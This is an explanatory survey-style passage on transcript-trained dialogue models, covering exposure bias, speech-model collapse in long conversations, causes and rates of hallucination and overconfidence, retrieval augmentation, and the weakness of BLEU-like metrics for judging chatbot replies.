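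Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose scrambling the word order of the history affects only one reply in 20, and in those replies it halves the probability of one word in ten. The average loss rises by 0.693/200, or about 0.0035 nats per word, which adds only 0.1 to a perplexity of 28.73. A person would notice the error if it turned "she left him" into "he left her".

Comparing raw perplexities across datasets is also misleading. Shuffling the turns raised the transformer's perplexity by 0.38 on synthetic restaurant-booking dialogues and by 0.82 on DailyDialog. But the booking dialogues are so predictable that their perplexity started at 1.07. In nats per word, the rise was about 0.30 for booking and 0.03 for DailyDialog, so the order of turns mattered roughly ten times as much in the booking task.

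The models relied heavily on the history when the task required it. In a game where two players work out which friend they have in common, keeping only the latest turn raised the transformer's perplexity from 10.63 to 30.74. Everyday chat may require less of it. *Investigating Effect of Dialogue History in Multilingual Task Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) found that even in dialogues with a task, most examples didn't need two turns of history. Allowing four turns instead of one raised the share of exactly correct outputs from 78.6% to 84.5%.

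A large rise in perplexity doesn't prove that a model uses earlier turns well, either. On Persona-Chat, reversing the order of the turns raised the plain recurrent network's perplexity by 13.11 points, while deleting the latest turn raised it by 6.10. Reversal removes no words, so much of the increase probably came from an input unlike anything in training. All of these networks had just two layers, so the results are weak evidence about the far larger models of 2026. They do show that putting earlier turns in the input doesn't guarantee that a model will use them.

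### A summary of each turn

An obvious response is to design a network around the structure of conversation. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, did this with a hierarchical encoder, which has three parts:

1. An encoder reads one turn word by word and compresses it into a vector.
2. A context network reads these vectors in order, one per turn, and updates a running summary of the conversation.
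3. A decoder writes the next turn from that summary.

The hierarchical network gives old information a shorter path. The film exchanges in the training data averaged 53 tokens over three turns, or about 18 per turn. In a plain recurrent network, information from the first turn goes through about 18 updates during the second turn, and each can overwrite part of it. In the hierarchical network, it goes through one update of the context network. Serban and colleagues also hoped that the running summary would represent common ground, the topics and concepts that two speakers share.

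The hierarchical design made almost no difference to perplexity. It reached 36.59, slightly worse than the plain network's 35.63. Training both first on 5.5 million question-and-answer pairs from film subtitles brought the plain network to 27.09 and the hierarchical one to 27.14. A version that also read each turn backwards reached 26.81. The extra data therefore helped far more than the architecture, but those pairs had only two turns each, so they can't have taught the network much about long conversations.

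This was a weak test of memory because there were only two earlier turns to remember. Serban and colleagues expected the advantage to grow with longer dialogues and more data. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes many later systems built on the hierarchical design. It also describes the criticism that the design treats all earlier turns alike, whether or not they matter to the next reply. Transformers such as DialoGPT then made the separate summary less necessary because they can use the earlier turns directly.

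### Drift and exposure bias

Some drift happens because the model's input is short. The subtitle model that Vinyals and Le trained received only the previous sentence as input, so it had no access to what was said five sentences earlier. If each reply has a 90% chance of keeping to the subject of the last one, ten replies in a row will all do so about 35% of the time. People change the subject too, so a perfect imitator would also wander, but a model cannot return to the original question, as a person can, once that question is no longer in its input.

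Another possible cause is teacher forcing. The decoder is trained on words that people wrote but in use reads its own, a mismatch called exposure bias. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that an early mistake can put the network in a situation it never met in training, where it is more likely to make another. How well a model recovers from mistakes matters more than how many it makes. If each word has a 1% chance of being a mistake, a 500-word conversation has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one, but a model that carries on sensibly afterwards may never lose the thread.

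Scheduled sampling tries to teach that recovery. Before each word of a training example, the program flips a weighted coin. With probability ε it gives the network the true previous word, and otherwise it gives a word that the network has just predicted. The target is still the next word that the person wrote. Training starts with ε near 1 and lowers it, for instance by the rule

ε(i) = k / (k + exp(i/k)),

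where i counts training steps and k sets the pace. With k = 1,000, ε is 0.999 at the start and reaches one half after about 6,900 steps. The network's own words enter the input, but nothing scores them, so this is still training without feedback.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on image captions, sentence parsing and speech recognition, but not on conversation. For captions, BLEU rose from 28.8 to 30.6, but it fell to 11.2 when the network was fed its own words from the start of training. Replacing some true words with random ones gave 29.2, so part of the benefit may come from practice with noisy input of any kind. On parsing, accuracy rose from 86.5 to 88.1, but Bengio and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method had reduced the mismatch or merely discouraged the network from memorising a small dataset.

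Scheduled sampling suits conversation less well than parsing, where a sentence usually has one correct parse. Suppose a person wrote "I am going home", and the network's prediction for the second word is "want". The input is now "I want", but the target is still "going", so training raises the probability of "I want going". Such mismatches will occur more often as the number of acceptable replies to a message grows. Another practical drawback, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out, is that the original algorithm has to generate words one after another during training.

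Better prediction should itself reduce exposure bias. If a model's probabilities exactly matched human ones, text sampled from it would look like human text, so the model would seldom have to continue text unlike its training data.

### Treating a guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate problem that better prediction doesn't remove. As in the calendar example, people's words in a transcript are evidence about a situation the model can't see. A model trained on the transcript learns to use that evidence, and then treats its own words as evidence too, although they aren't based on the situation.

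Suppose a café serves burgers on half of days and tacos on the other half. In the transcripts, staff, who can see the menu, name the right dish 95% of the time. Customers ask "Isn't it tacos today?" four times as often on taco days as on burger days, whatever the staff have told them. A model that imitates these transcripts perfectly now plays a member of staff, but its input doesn't include the menu.

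1. A customer asks what is on the menu, and the model samples "Burgers." The chance of a burger day is still 50%, because the model was guessing.
2. After a real employee says "Burgers", the chance of a burger day is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. The model's next predictions rest on those odds.
3. The customer asks "Isn't it tacos today?" This divides the odds by four, to 4.75 to 1, which still makes burgers about 83% likely.
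4. Without the guess, the odds would have started at 1 to 1, and the customer's question would have made tacos 80% likely.

The model will probably keep answering "Burgers" when the only real evidence favours tacos. If it gives that answer again, and each answer in the transcripts reflects an independent look at the menu, the odds in favour of burgers rise to about 90 to 1.

In symbols, the model in effect uses

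P(menu | conversation) ∝ P(menu) · P(model's answer | menu) · P(customer's question | menu, model's answer).

The correct calculation leaves out the middle factor. In causal inference terms, the model's answer is an intervention, an action the model took, so it should count as evidence only through its effects, such as the customer's reaction.

Ortega and colleagues simulated the problem with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who knows the best arm and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If the model counts its own choices as the expert's, pulling an arm multiplies by six the odds that this arm is best rather than any given other. A failure to pay divides those odds by only three, so a losing pull still doubles them. In one of three runs of 20 pulls, the model settled almost at once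 on a wrong arm. When its own choices didn't count as evidence, it came to favour the best arm in all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm in conversation when the user's words give plenty of information about the hidden situation, and more when those words are scarce or ambiguous. Sometimes a model should be bound by what it has said. If a chatbot with no assigned persona calls itself a lawyer, that settles its job, and later replies should fit. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about causal order, which is that a choice does settle the matter if it comes first and determines the situation. So the same habit that keeps an invented speaker consistent can also make the model stick to a mistaken claim about a menu.

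To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then asking an expert, who knows the hidden situation, what they would have done at that point. More transcripts won't solve the problem, because they record what people did after other people's words, not after the model's.

### Speech models over an hour

Long spoken conversations put much more of a model's own output back into its input. Full-duplex models generate something at every time step, even if it is only silence. At 12.5 steps a second, that is 45,000 steps an hour. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played five such models the same 40 recordings of one person's side of a conversation, for up to an hour. Because a recording can't react, they also ran 40 live sessions of up to 20 minutes in which a language model with a synthetic voice played the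 other speaker.

These models are not transcript-trained in the strict sense. The best documented is Moshi, an open-source model from the laboratory Kyutai. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) says it was trained first on text, then on speech and text together, then on two-way conversation. Lu, Wang and colleagues report in *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) that Moshi learned to handle simultaneous speech partly from Fisher, a collection of real telephone calls. However, according to *TurnGuide* (2025), Moshi's final training stage did not use Fisher, and *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) mentions 20,000 hours of spoken dialogue synthesised from text. The accounts are compatible if the telephone calls were used at an earlier stage.

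Developers use synthetic speech because recordings with each speaker on a separate track are scarce. Nakata, Saito and colleagues (2026) write in *DialogueSidon* that the Fisher corpus has about 2,000 hours, and that synthetic conversations often lack natural overlaps and timing. Kim and colleagues grouped the five models by how they manage memory rather than by training data, so their results can't show what training on human conversations alone would have produced.

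Every model either broke down or ran out of memory. In one session, PersonaPlex introduced itself sensibly as Alex from the Seattle area. After six minutes it was repeating "you go back to your normal life". It fell silent at nine or ten minutes, and by 13 minutes it was producing strings such as "core offensive of the core the good blue". The order of these failures varied. On the recordings, Moshi usually went silent first, at about nine minutes, and began producing gibberish at about 13. It started repeating itself at about 20 minutes, in the runs where it did so.

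Moshi and PersonaPlex keep only the latest 3,000 steps (four minutes) of a conversation, so they can run indefinitely. The other three models keep the whole conversation until they reach a limit. Raon-SpeechChat stopped after about five minutes. Lychee-FD lasted 10.9 minutes, but repeated itself in 37.5% of runs and produced gibberish in 30%. BayLing-Duplex lasted up to 17.5 minutes, but repeated itself in 55% of runs, produced gibberish in 90% and went silent in all of them.

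### The discarded memory entry

Kim and colleagues traced the causes in Moshi and PersonaPlex. At each step, a transformer stores an entry in its memory that later steps can use. Once the memory is full, these two models delete the oldest entry whenever they add a new one, starting with the first entry of the conversation, which is the only one computed with nothing before it.

Gibberish depended on whether that one entry stayed in memory. When the researchers kept it and let the rest of the memory slide as usual, no run in the experiment reached gibberish. Keeping a different early entry instead failed in at least some runs, and keeping more early entries didn't help further. A longer memory delayed silence and gibberish roughly in proportion, which fits this explanation. Gibberish appeared at the expected time even when the input was pure silence, so the content of the conversation can't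 have been the cause.

A likely explanation is that the models always had such an entry during training. If training cuts conversations into segments and starts each with an empty memory, the network can come to rely on an entry that disappears when the model runs for a long time. Kim and colleagues confirmed that Moshi's published fine-tuning code works this way, but did not confirm it for Moshi's earlier training or for PersonaPlex. The problem resembles exposure bias because conditions in use differ from those in training, but here the difference is in what the memory contains, not in who wrote the words.

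Saying a word also made the models more likely to repeat it. To test this, the researchers forced each model to say "purple", which had not come up in the previous two minutes, between 0 and 32 times. They then counted how often it said the word unprompted over the next 20 seconds. With no insertions, neither model said it. After 32, "purple" made up 28.4% of PersonaPlex's words. Moshi's share also rose, but stayed below 10%. A model could learn some of this from people, who also reuse words, but a person would not keep repeating one this way.

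The two fixes require no retraining. One keeps the first memory entry. The other lowers the score of any word the model has used recently, then raises all word scores equally so that the model doesn't become less likely to speak. If both sides have been quiet for 30 seconds, it also gradually makes silence less likely. These are the numbers of runs, out of 40 recordings, in which each failure occurred:

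| Model | Repetition | Long silence | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, unchanged | 26 | 40 | 40 |
| Moshi, first entry kept | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Moshi, word penalty only | 0 | 37 | 40 |
| Moshi, both fixes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| PersonaPlex, unchanged | 36 | 34 | 40 |
| PersonaPlex, both fixes | 1 | 19 | 0 |

With both fixes, gibberish fell from 100% of runs to 0% in each model, and repetition fell from 65% to 0% in Moshi and from 90% to 2.5% in PersonaPlex. The fixes didn't change the weights learned through next-step prediction, so the training objective alone can't explain the collapse. Much of it came from deleting one memory entry. The deletion explains less of the repetition in PersonaPlex, which still repeated itself in 34 of 40 runs of 20 minutes with the entry kept but no word penalty.

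The repetition figures somewhat understate the problem because they come from the text the models generate alongside their speech. When Kim and colleagues ran speech recognition on the audio, they found repetition in all 40 unchanged runs of each model, and in two to eight runs with both fixes, depending on the model and the recogniser. The penalty also suppresses words that people repeat naturally. Listeners comparing two versions of Moshi tended to prefer the one without the penalty early in a conversation, but the one with it by the middle.

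Keeping the first entry can't help BayLing-Duplex, which collapsed without having discarded anything. Kim and colleagues did not find out why.

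## Replies without a basis in fact

When Vinyals and Le questioned the subtitle model, it gave wrong answers in the same tone as right ones. It answered "three, i think" when asked how many legs a spider has and "four, i think" when asked about a cat. It answered "seventy-two" for ten minus two and "four" for two plus two. Users therefore can't tell from the wording which answers to believe.

A factual statement with no basis in the conversation, in a supplied source or in the world is an unsupported claim, often called a hallucination. The term covers several faults:

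- A false claim about the world, such as a three-legged spider. An encyclopedia is enough to expose it.
- A claim that goes beyond a source. If a developer gives the model an article about Elvis Presley and the reply mentions a concert that isn't in it, the article doesn't support the claim, even if the concert took place.
- A claim to an experience that the model never had, such as crying at a film. A user only needs to know that the speaker is a program.

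Researchers define hallucination differently, which makes their error rates hard to compare. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats any plausible falsehood as a hallucination, including a wrong count of the letters in a word. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) excludes faulty reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3.

### Experiences that belong to someone else

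For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected conversations in which one speaker could look things up in Wikipedia. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) reprints an exchange from one of these, about favourite Elvis songs. The speaker with access to Wikipedia chose "Hound Dog" and added, "My grandpa heard Elvis sing it live in Memphis."

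A person who says a relative saw Elvis may well be telling the truth, but neither the conversation nor Wikipedia shows whether it is true, just as the transcripts in the calendar example don't show who is free tonight. A model trained on such exchanges learns that people discussing Elvis sometimes mention a relative who saw him. If the model says the same about itself, the claim is false because it has no relatives.

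A model that perfectly imitated people in conversation would claim to have had human experiences as often as people do. Removing falsehoods from the training data wouldn't prevent this, because these sentences were true when people wrote them and become false only when a program produces them.

Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, estimated how much dialogue data is like this by asking crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully give the second turn in about 900 two-turn exchanges from nine sources. The workers said it could for almost every reply in a collection of booking dialogues. They judged about 14% of the informed speaker's replies in Wizard of Wikipedia impossible for a machine, along with 20% of Reddit replies, 30% of small talk between crowdworkers, and about a third of replies from BlenderBot, the Facebook chatbot. With only about 100 exchanges per source, the small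 gap between BlenderBot and the small talk may be chance, so BlenderBot's figure is roughly what imitating small talk would produce.

About half of the persona sentences from Persona-Chat also failed, so a developer who supplies a persona to keep an invented identity stable may be adding impossible claims. The ratings are noisy, though. Gros and colleagues sorted 215 written explanations for low ratings, and the largest group, with 80 explanations, had unclear reasoning.

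*Mirages* (2023) cites a similar figure from a 2021 study, in which a quarter of dialogue systems' responses claimed human abilities or activities. The paper also describes a proposal to use reinforcement learning, a form of feedback, to suppress claims of bodily experience.

### The datasets or the models?

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, asked whether unsupported claims come from the training data or from the models. They used Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, three collections of conversations between people who had a passage of text to draw on. Two linguists read 200 human replies from each. They marked a reply as unsupported if any part of it went beyond the passage, even if that part was true, and they counted opinions and feelings as going beyond it.

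Dziri and colleagues then trained three models on each collection, and the same linguists judged their replies to 200 test examples. GPT-2 simply received the passage and the conversation as one text. DoHA has separate attention mechanisms for the two. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with extra labels in its input that steer it towards objective, supported replies. These are the percentages of replies that were at least partly unsupported:

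| Who replied | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Both the training data and the models contribute to replies without a basis in fact. People went beyond the passage they were given in over 60% of their replies, and between 51% and 62% of their unsupported replies were disclosures of opinions, feelings or experiences. Such disclosures are normal in conversation, and a model that imitated people perfectly would make them just as often.

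Imitation doesn't explain the further 15 to 19 percentage points in GPT-2's replies. The gap was wider for replies that were unsupported throughout, which on Wizard of Wikipedia made up 19.7% of people's replies and 66.0% of GPT-2's. With samples of 200, gaps of less than about nine points could be due to chance, including DoHA's on the first two collections. The human figure also depends on who labels the replies. Crowdworkers labelled 74.4% of 4,000 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia as unsupported, but they didn't label the models' replies.

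Dziri and colleagues suggested several causes for the amplification, including exposure bias and the decoding rule, but did not test them. The decoding rule is a plausible cause. They used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6, which discards the least likely continuations at each step, up to 40% of the total probability. If a stock opinion such as "I love that movie" is always among the most likely continuations, this rule will produce it more often than people do.

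CTRL had the lowest rate on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42.0% of its replies there stuck to the passage without cooperating in the conversation, compared with 8.5% of people's. Most of these replies copied large chunks of the passage, whatever the other speaker had said.

### Sounding sure

An unsupported claim does more harm if it sounds certain. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues report that BlenderBot, when asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, answered, "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material."

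BlenderBot answered 5,000 trivia questions, and people rated each answer for correctness and for how confident it sounded. 4.8% of the answers were correct. BlenderBot answered 29.45% of the questions confidently, and about 14% of those answers were correct.

Its settings explain a little of this. Mielke and colleagues used the configuration that people had found most engaging, which required at least 20 tokens per reply and so ruled out a plain "I don't know". Removing both that minimum and the final round of training on conversations raised accuracy on another set of questions from 5.0% to 6.9%.

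The training data are another likely cause. People who answer a question online usually think they know the answer, and many who don't know say nothing. The model learns confident wording from people who knew the answer, and uses it whether or not its weights contain the answer.

Mielke and colleagues then trained a small second network to predict, from BlenderBot's internal state, whether an answer was right. Its predicted probabilities were off by 1.8 percentage points on average. It did almost as well without access to the answer, so it may mainly have learned which questions BlenderBot tends to get wrong. They used these predictions to choose how confident each reworded answer should sound, and the accuracy of confidently worded answers rose from 13.7% to 38.9%.

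Most of that gain came from the model giving far fewer confident answers. On 3,793 test questions, confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72, and correct ones among them fell from about 145 to 28. The method also uses feedback, because the training program checked the model's own answers and discarded wrong ones before fine-tuning.

### Why a well-fitted model still makes errors

False training data is an obvious source of false replies. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true. Their argument extends a result by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and it works by comparing writing true statements with recognising them:

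1. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E. If the statements are birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
2. Make a quiz in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random.
3. Turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
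4. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a share m of the errors. There are m|E| of these, each with a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them with a probability of more than m.
5. Suppose it also wrongly rejects a share v of the valid items. The model gives each rejected statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones among them add up to very little. But a well-fitted model gives the rejected statements as a whole about as much probability as the training distribution does, which is v. Most of that probability must therefore fall on errors.

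The classifier's error rate on the quiz is (m + v)/2. Adding the two contributions gives

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V|/|E| is small when there are far more wrong statements than right ones. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to accepted statements and the total that the training distribution gives them. Maximum likelihood training tends to make δ small, because if the model gave these statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would lower the loss. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit the data badly, since people in the data state birthdays.

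Telling true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. If somebody's birthday never appears in the data, no classifier can pick out the right date. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's method, in which the share of examples seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

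For a finite amount of data the guarantee is weaker. With N training examples and a share s seen only once, the bound for birthdays is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. If s is 0.2 and δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples, but 18.0% for a hundred million.

"Seventy-two" needs a different explanation, because subtraction does follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors of that type to a poor model. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word first, counts letters reliably.

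This is also not an argument against imitation as a goal. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model whose probabilities exactly matched error-free training data would make no errors, but say that it would need a prohibitive amount of data. Their theory does not cover the claim about a grandfather in Memphis, because they judge a reply from the prompt and the reply alone, and whether that claim is true depends on who is speaking. A model that matched the data perfectly would still make false claims of this kind about itself.

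*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala gets looser as the collection of documents grows, and beyond a certain size guarantees nothing. This might suggest that enough data would solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala remove the dependence on size by also assuming, roughly, that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. The 2025 argument about rare facts relies on a similar assumption, that the right answer to each question is random and independent of every other answer.

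That is reasonable for birthdays, but less reasonable for much of what people discuss. Someone's home town, for example, is a good clue to their first language, so a model can often guess the language without having seen it stated. The bound therefore explains invented dates and titles better than it explains false statements in general.

### "I don't know" scores zero

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models helps hallucinations persist through the later training that turns base models into assistants. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

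They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) went further, saying that later training destroys calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. One piece of evidence is that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. However, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that later training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions. Their argument about grading is based on reasoning about incentives and a survey of benchmarks. Training the same model under both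 scoring rules and comparing the results would be a more direct test.

### Giving the model something to read

Dinan and colleagues complain that sequence-to-sequence chatbots "generate and hope", relying on whatever their weights store. They instead gave the model relevant text. Their dataset, Wizard of Wikipedia, has 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, in which an expert with a search tool talks to a curious learner. The model is trained to take the expert's place. According to *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020), models with a memory for the retrieved text did better than models without one in both automatic and human evaluations.

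Shuster and colleagues tested retrieval from all of Wikipedia. One network turns the conversation into a vector, and the program finds the passages whose stored vectors match it best and adds them to the model's input. On familiar topics, five retrieved passages lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 11.6, and the passage that the human expert had used lowered it to 7.9. The drop from 14.8 to 7.9 is about 0.63 nats per token, which is a large part of the original difficulty of predicting the replies.

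Raters judged 100 replies from each model about topics absent from the training conversations. RAG-Token can use a different passage for each word it writes, while FiD-RAG combines all the passages before it starts writing.

| Model | Passages | Replies with false content | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
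| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

The fall in false content is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 replies per model. It may be somewhat overstated, because the raters were researchers from the lab that ran the study. FiD-RAG's rate of false content more than doubled when it received 25 passages instead of five, perhaps because it had more chances to mix up facts from different pages.

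In the sample replies, the model without retrieval said that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it correctly gave his birth year as 1977 but called him the current manager of Monaco, which was true when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made but was now out of date. The same reply began "I love him too!", so retrieval didn't stop the model from claiming to have feelings about him.

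### Rates in 2026

Many assistants can now search the web, but they still make unsupported claims. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less but still does so.

To measure the problem in conversations, Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and had a language model play a user who asks follow-up questions. The assistant had to cite a source for its factual claims. Outside programming, a second program extracted each claim, looked up the full source and marked the claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. Even when models found a real source, they often attributed details to it that it didn't contain. Errors also became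 more common in later turns, as models built on their earlier mistakes.

These rates are high partly because the questions deliberately target obscure details. On LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had an error rate of around 1% even without searching. The rates also depend on an imperfect automatic judge, which agreed with people on whether a source supported a claim in 87.9% of cases, while two people agreed with each other in 92.5%. That check covered only ten responses. Comparing the rates with and without search is more informative than either rate alone, because the questions were the same.

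Programming allows a comparison over a longer period, because a software package either exists or doesn't. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five recent models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned. The best model in a comparable 2024 test invented 3.59%. The ranking depends heavily on the measure used, as GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest rate per response (2.15%), because it refused 31.51% of the requests.

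## Judging replies that have no single right answer

If someone suggests seeing a film tonight, "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" and "Nah, let's do something active" are both good replies. Lowe uses this pair in his slides on neural chatbots because the two replies mean opposite things and have no words in common. If the transcript contains the first, a program that scores replies by the words they share with the recorded one will give the second no credit.

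Comparing a reply with a single reference answer can penalize good replies that are worded differently. This matters little for translation, where good versions of a sentence tend to overlap. In conversation, even a second person's reply to the same invitation would often fail the comparison. Researchers therefore need another standard for judging a chatbot's replies, or a good reason to trust this one.

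### Counting shared words

BLEU, the score that many chatbot papers report, comes from machine translation. It starts with the share P(n) of the proposed reply's n-word sequences that also occur in the recorded reply. BLEU-N combines these shares for every length up to N and multiplies the result by b, a penalty for replies shorter than the recorded one:

BLEU-N = b × [P(1) × P(2) × … × P(N)]^(1/N)

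If the proposed reply to the invitation is "Nah, the film about Turing looks terrible", five of its seven words and four of its six word pairs occur in the recorded reply. The two replies are equally long, so b is 1 and BLEU-2 is the square root of 5/7 × 4/6, or about 0.69. "Nah, let's do something active" scores 0. Both proposed replies turn the invitation down, but only the first mentions the same film as the recorded reply.

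A reply's BLEU score also doesn't depend on the message it answers. Lowe points out that "let's do something active" would be irrelevant if the friend had asked about good films to see, but its score would stay the same.

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, checked such scores against human opinion. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu help channels, and collected five possible replies to each. One came at random from elsewhere in the data, two came from retrieval systems, one from a hierarchical network and one from a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues excluded two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest.

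These are rank correlations between each score and the ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, and ROUGE measures the longest shared sequence of words, allowing gaps.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of average word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
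| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The raters largely agreed with each other, so the task wasn't too subjective to rate. On Ubuntu, none of the automatic scores correlated significantly with the ratings. On Twitter, BLEU-4 seems to track the ratings fairly well, but only four replies shared enough text with the recorded one to get more than a negligible score. For the others, a small smoothing constant made BLEU-4 a noisy version of BLEU-2.

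Even the Twitter result was largely an artefact. Preprocessing had left a speaker marker at the start of every utterance, and BLEU counted these markers as matching text. Lowe's slides mention the correction, and *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives the new figures. Without the markers, the correlation with the ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.07 for BLEU-2 and from 0.34 to 0.14 for BLEU-4, and neither of the new correlations was significant. With only 100 replies, a true correlation of 0.2 would still be quite possible. But in a larger set of 4,104 Twitter replies, the correlation for BLEU-2 was just 0.04, which makes a true correlation of 0.2 unlikely.

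BLEU's inventors meant it to be averaged over a whole test set. Averaging can cancel out errors on single replies, so a score that is useless for judging one reply can still rank systems correctly. In translation, BLEU's averages once correlated with human opinion at 0.99 across five systems. Lowe and colleagues ran the same check on four sources of Twitter replies and got 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4. Four sources are too few to prove BLEU useless for ranking chatbots, but these results don't suggest that it works. A small gain in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has improved, unless human ratings also rose.

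A large and statistically solid difference in scores can also mislead. On the Ubuntu data, the hierarchical network had a word-vector score of 0.580 and a simpler network had 0.130, with a margin of error of 0.003. This gap doesn't establish that the hierarchical network's replies were much better, because the word-vector score had no significant relation to what people thought of Ubuntu replies.

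### Picking the recorded reply from a list

Another way to use the recorded reply is to mix it with wrong ones and ask the model to pick it out. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (Lowe, Serban and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people can do this. Each question showed part of a conversation, the real next message and four messages drawn at random from the same collection, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

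| Who chose | Films | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowdworkers | 65.9% | 74.1% | 52.9% |
| Eight computer science students | 69.7% | 88.4% | 83.8% |
| Neural network | 50.6% | 66.9% | 66.2% |

The network beat the crowdworkers on Ubuntu questions, probably more because the crowdworkers did poorly than because the network did well. About 71% of the crowdworkers had never used Ubuntu, and the students spent around 50% longer on the survey than they did. Ten crowdworkers who claimed to know Ubuntu well did no better than the others.

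The students missed the real next line in about 30% of the film questions, though this estimate is rough because there were so few students. Film lines are often short and generic, and the text leaves out things that viewers can see, so a randomly drawn line may be as good a reply as the real one. A model that scores 70% on such a test could therefore be close to the best score possible from the text alone.

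The test also measures only recognition. A network can pick a sensible reply out of five and still write "I don't know" when it has to produce its own.

### A network that predicts ratings

Lowe and colleagues hoped to get past word matching by training a network, called ADEM, to predict the rating a person would give. Crowdworkers rated 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations from 1 to 5. ADEM turns the conversation, the recorded reply and the proposed reply into vectors c, r and x, and calculates

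score = (c · Mx + r · Nx − α) / β,

where training sets the matrices M and N, and the constants α and β start the scores off in the range from 1 to 5. The term with c is high when the proposed reply fits the conversation, and the term with r is high when it resembles the recorded reply. "Let's do something active" could therefore score well without mentioning Turing. Training minimises the squared difference between the score and the human rating.

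ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings on 616 replies held back for testing, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. A version of ADEM without access to the recorded reply still reached 0.37.

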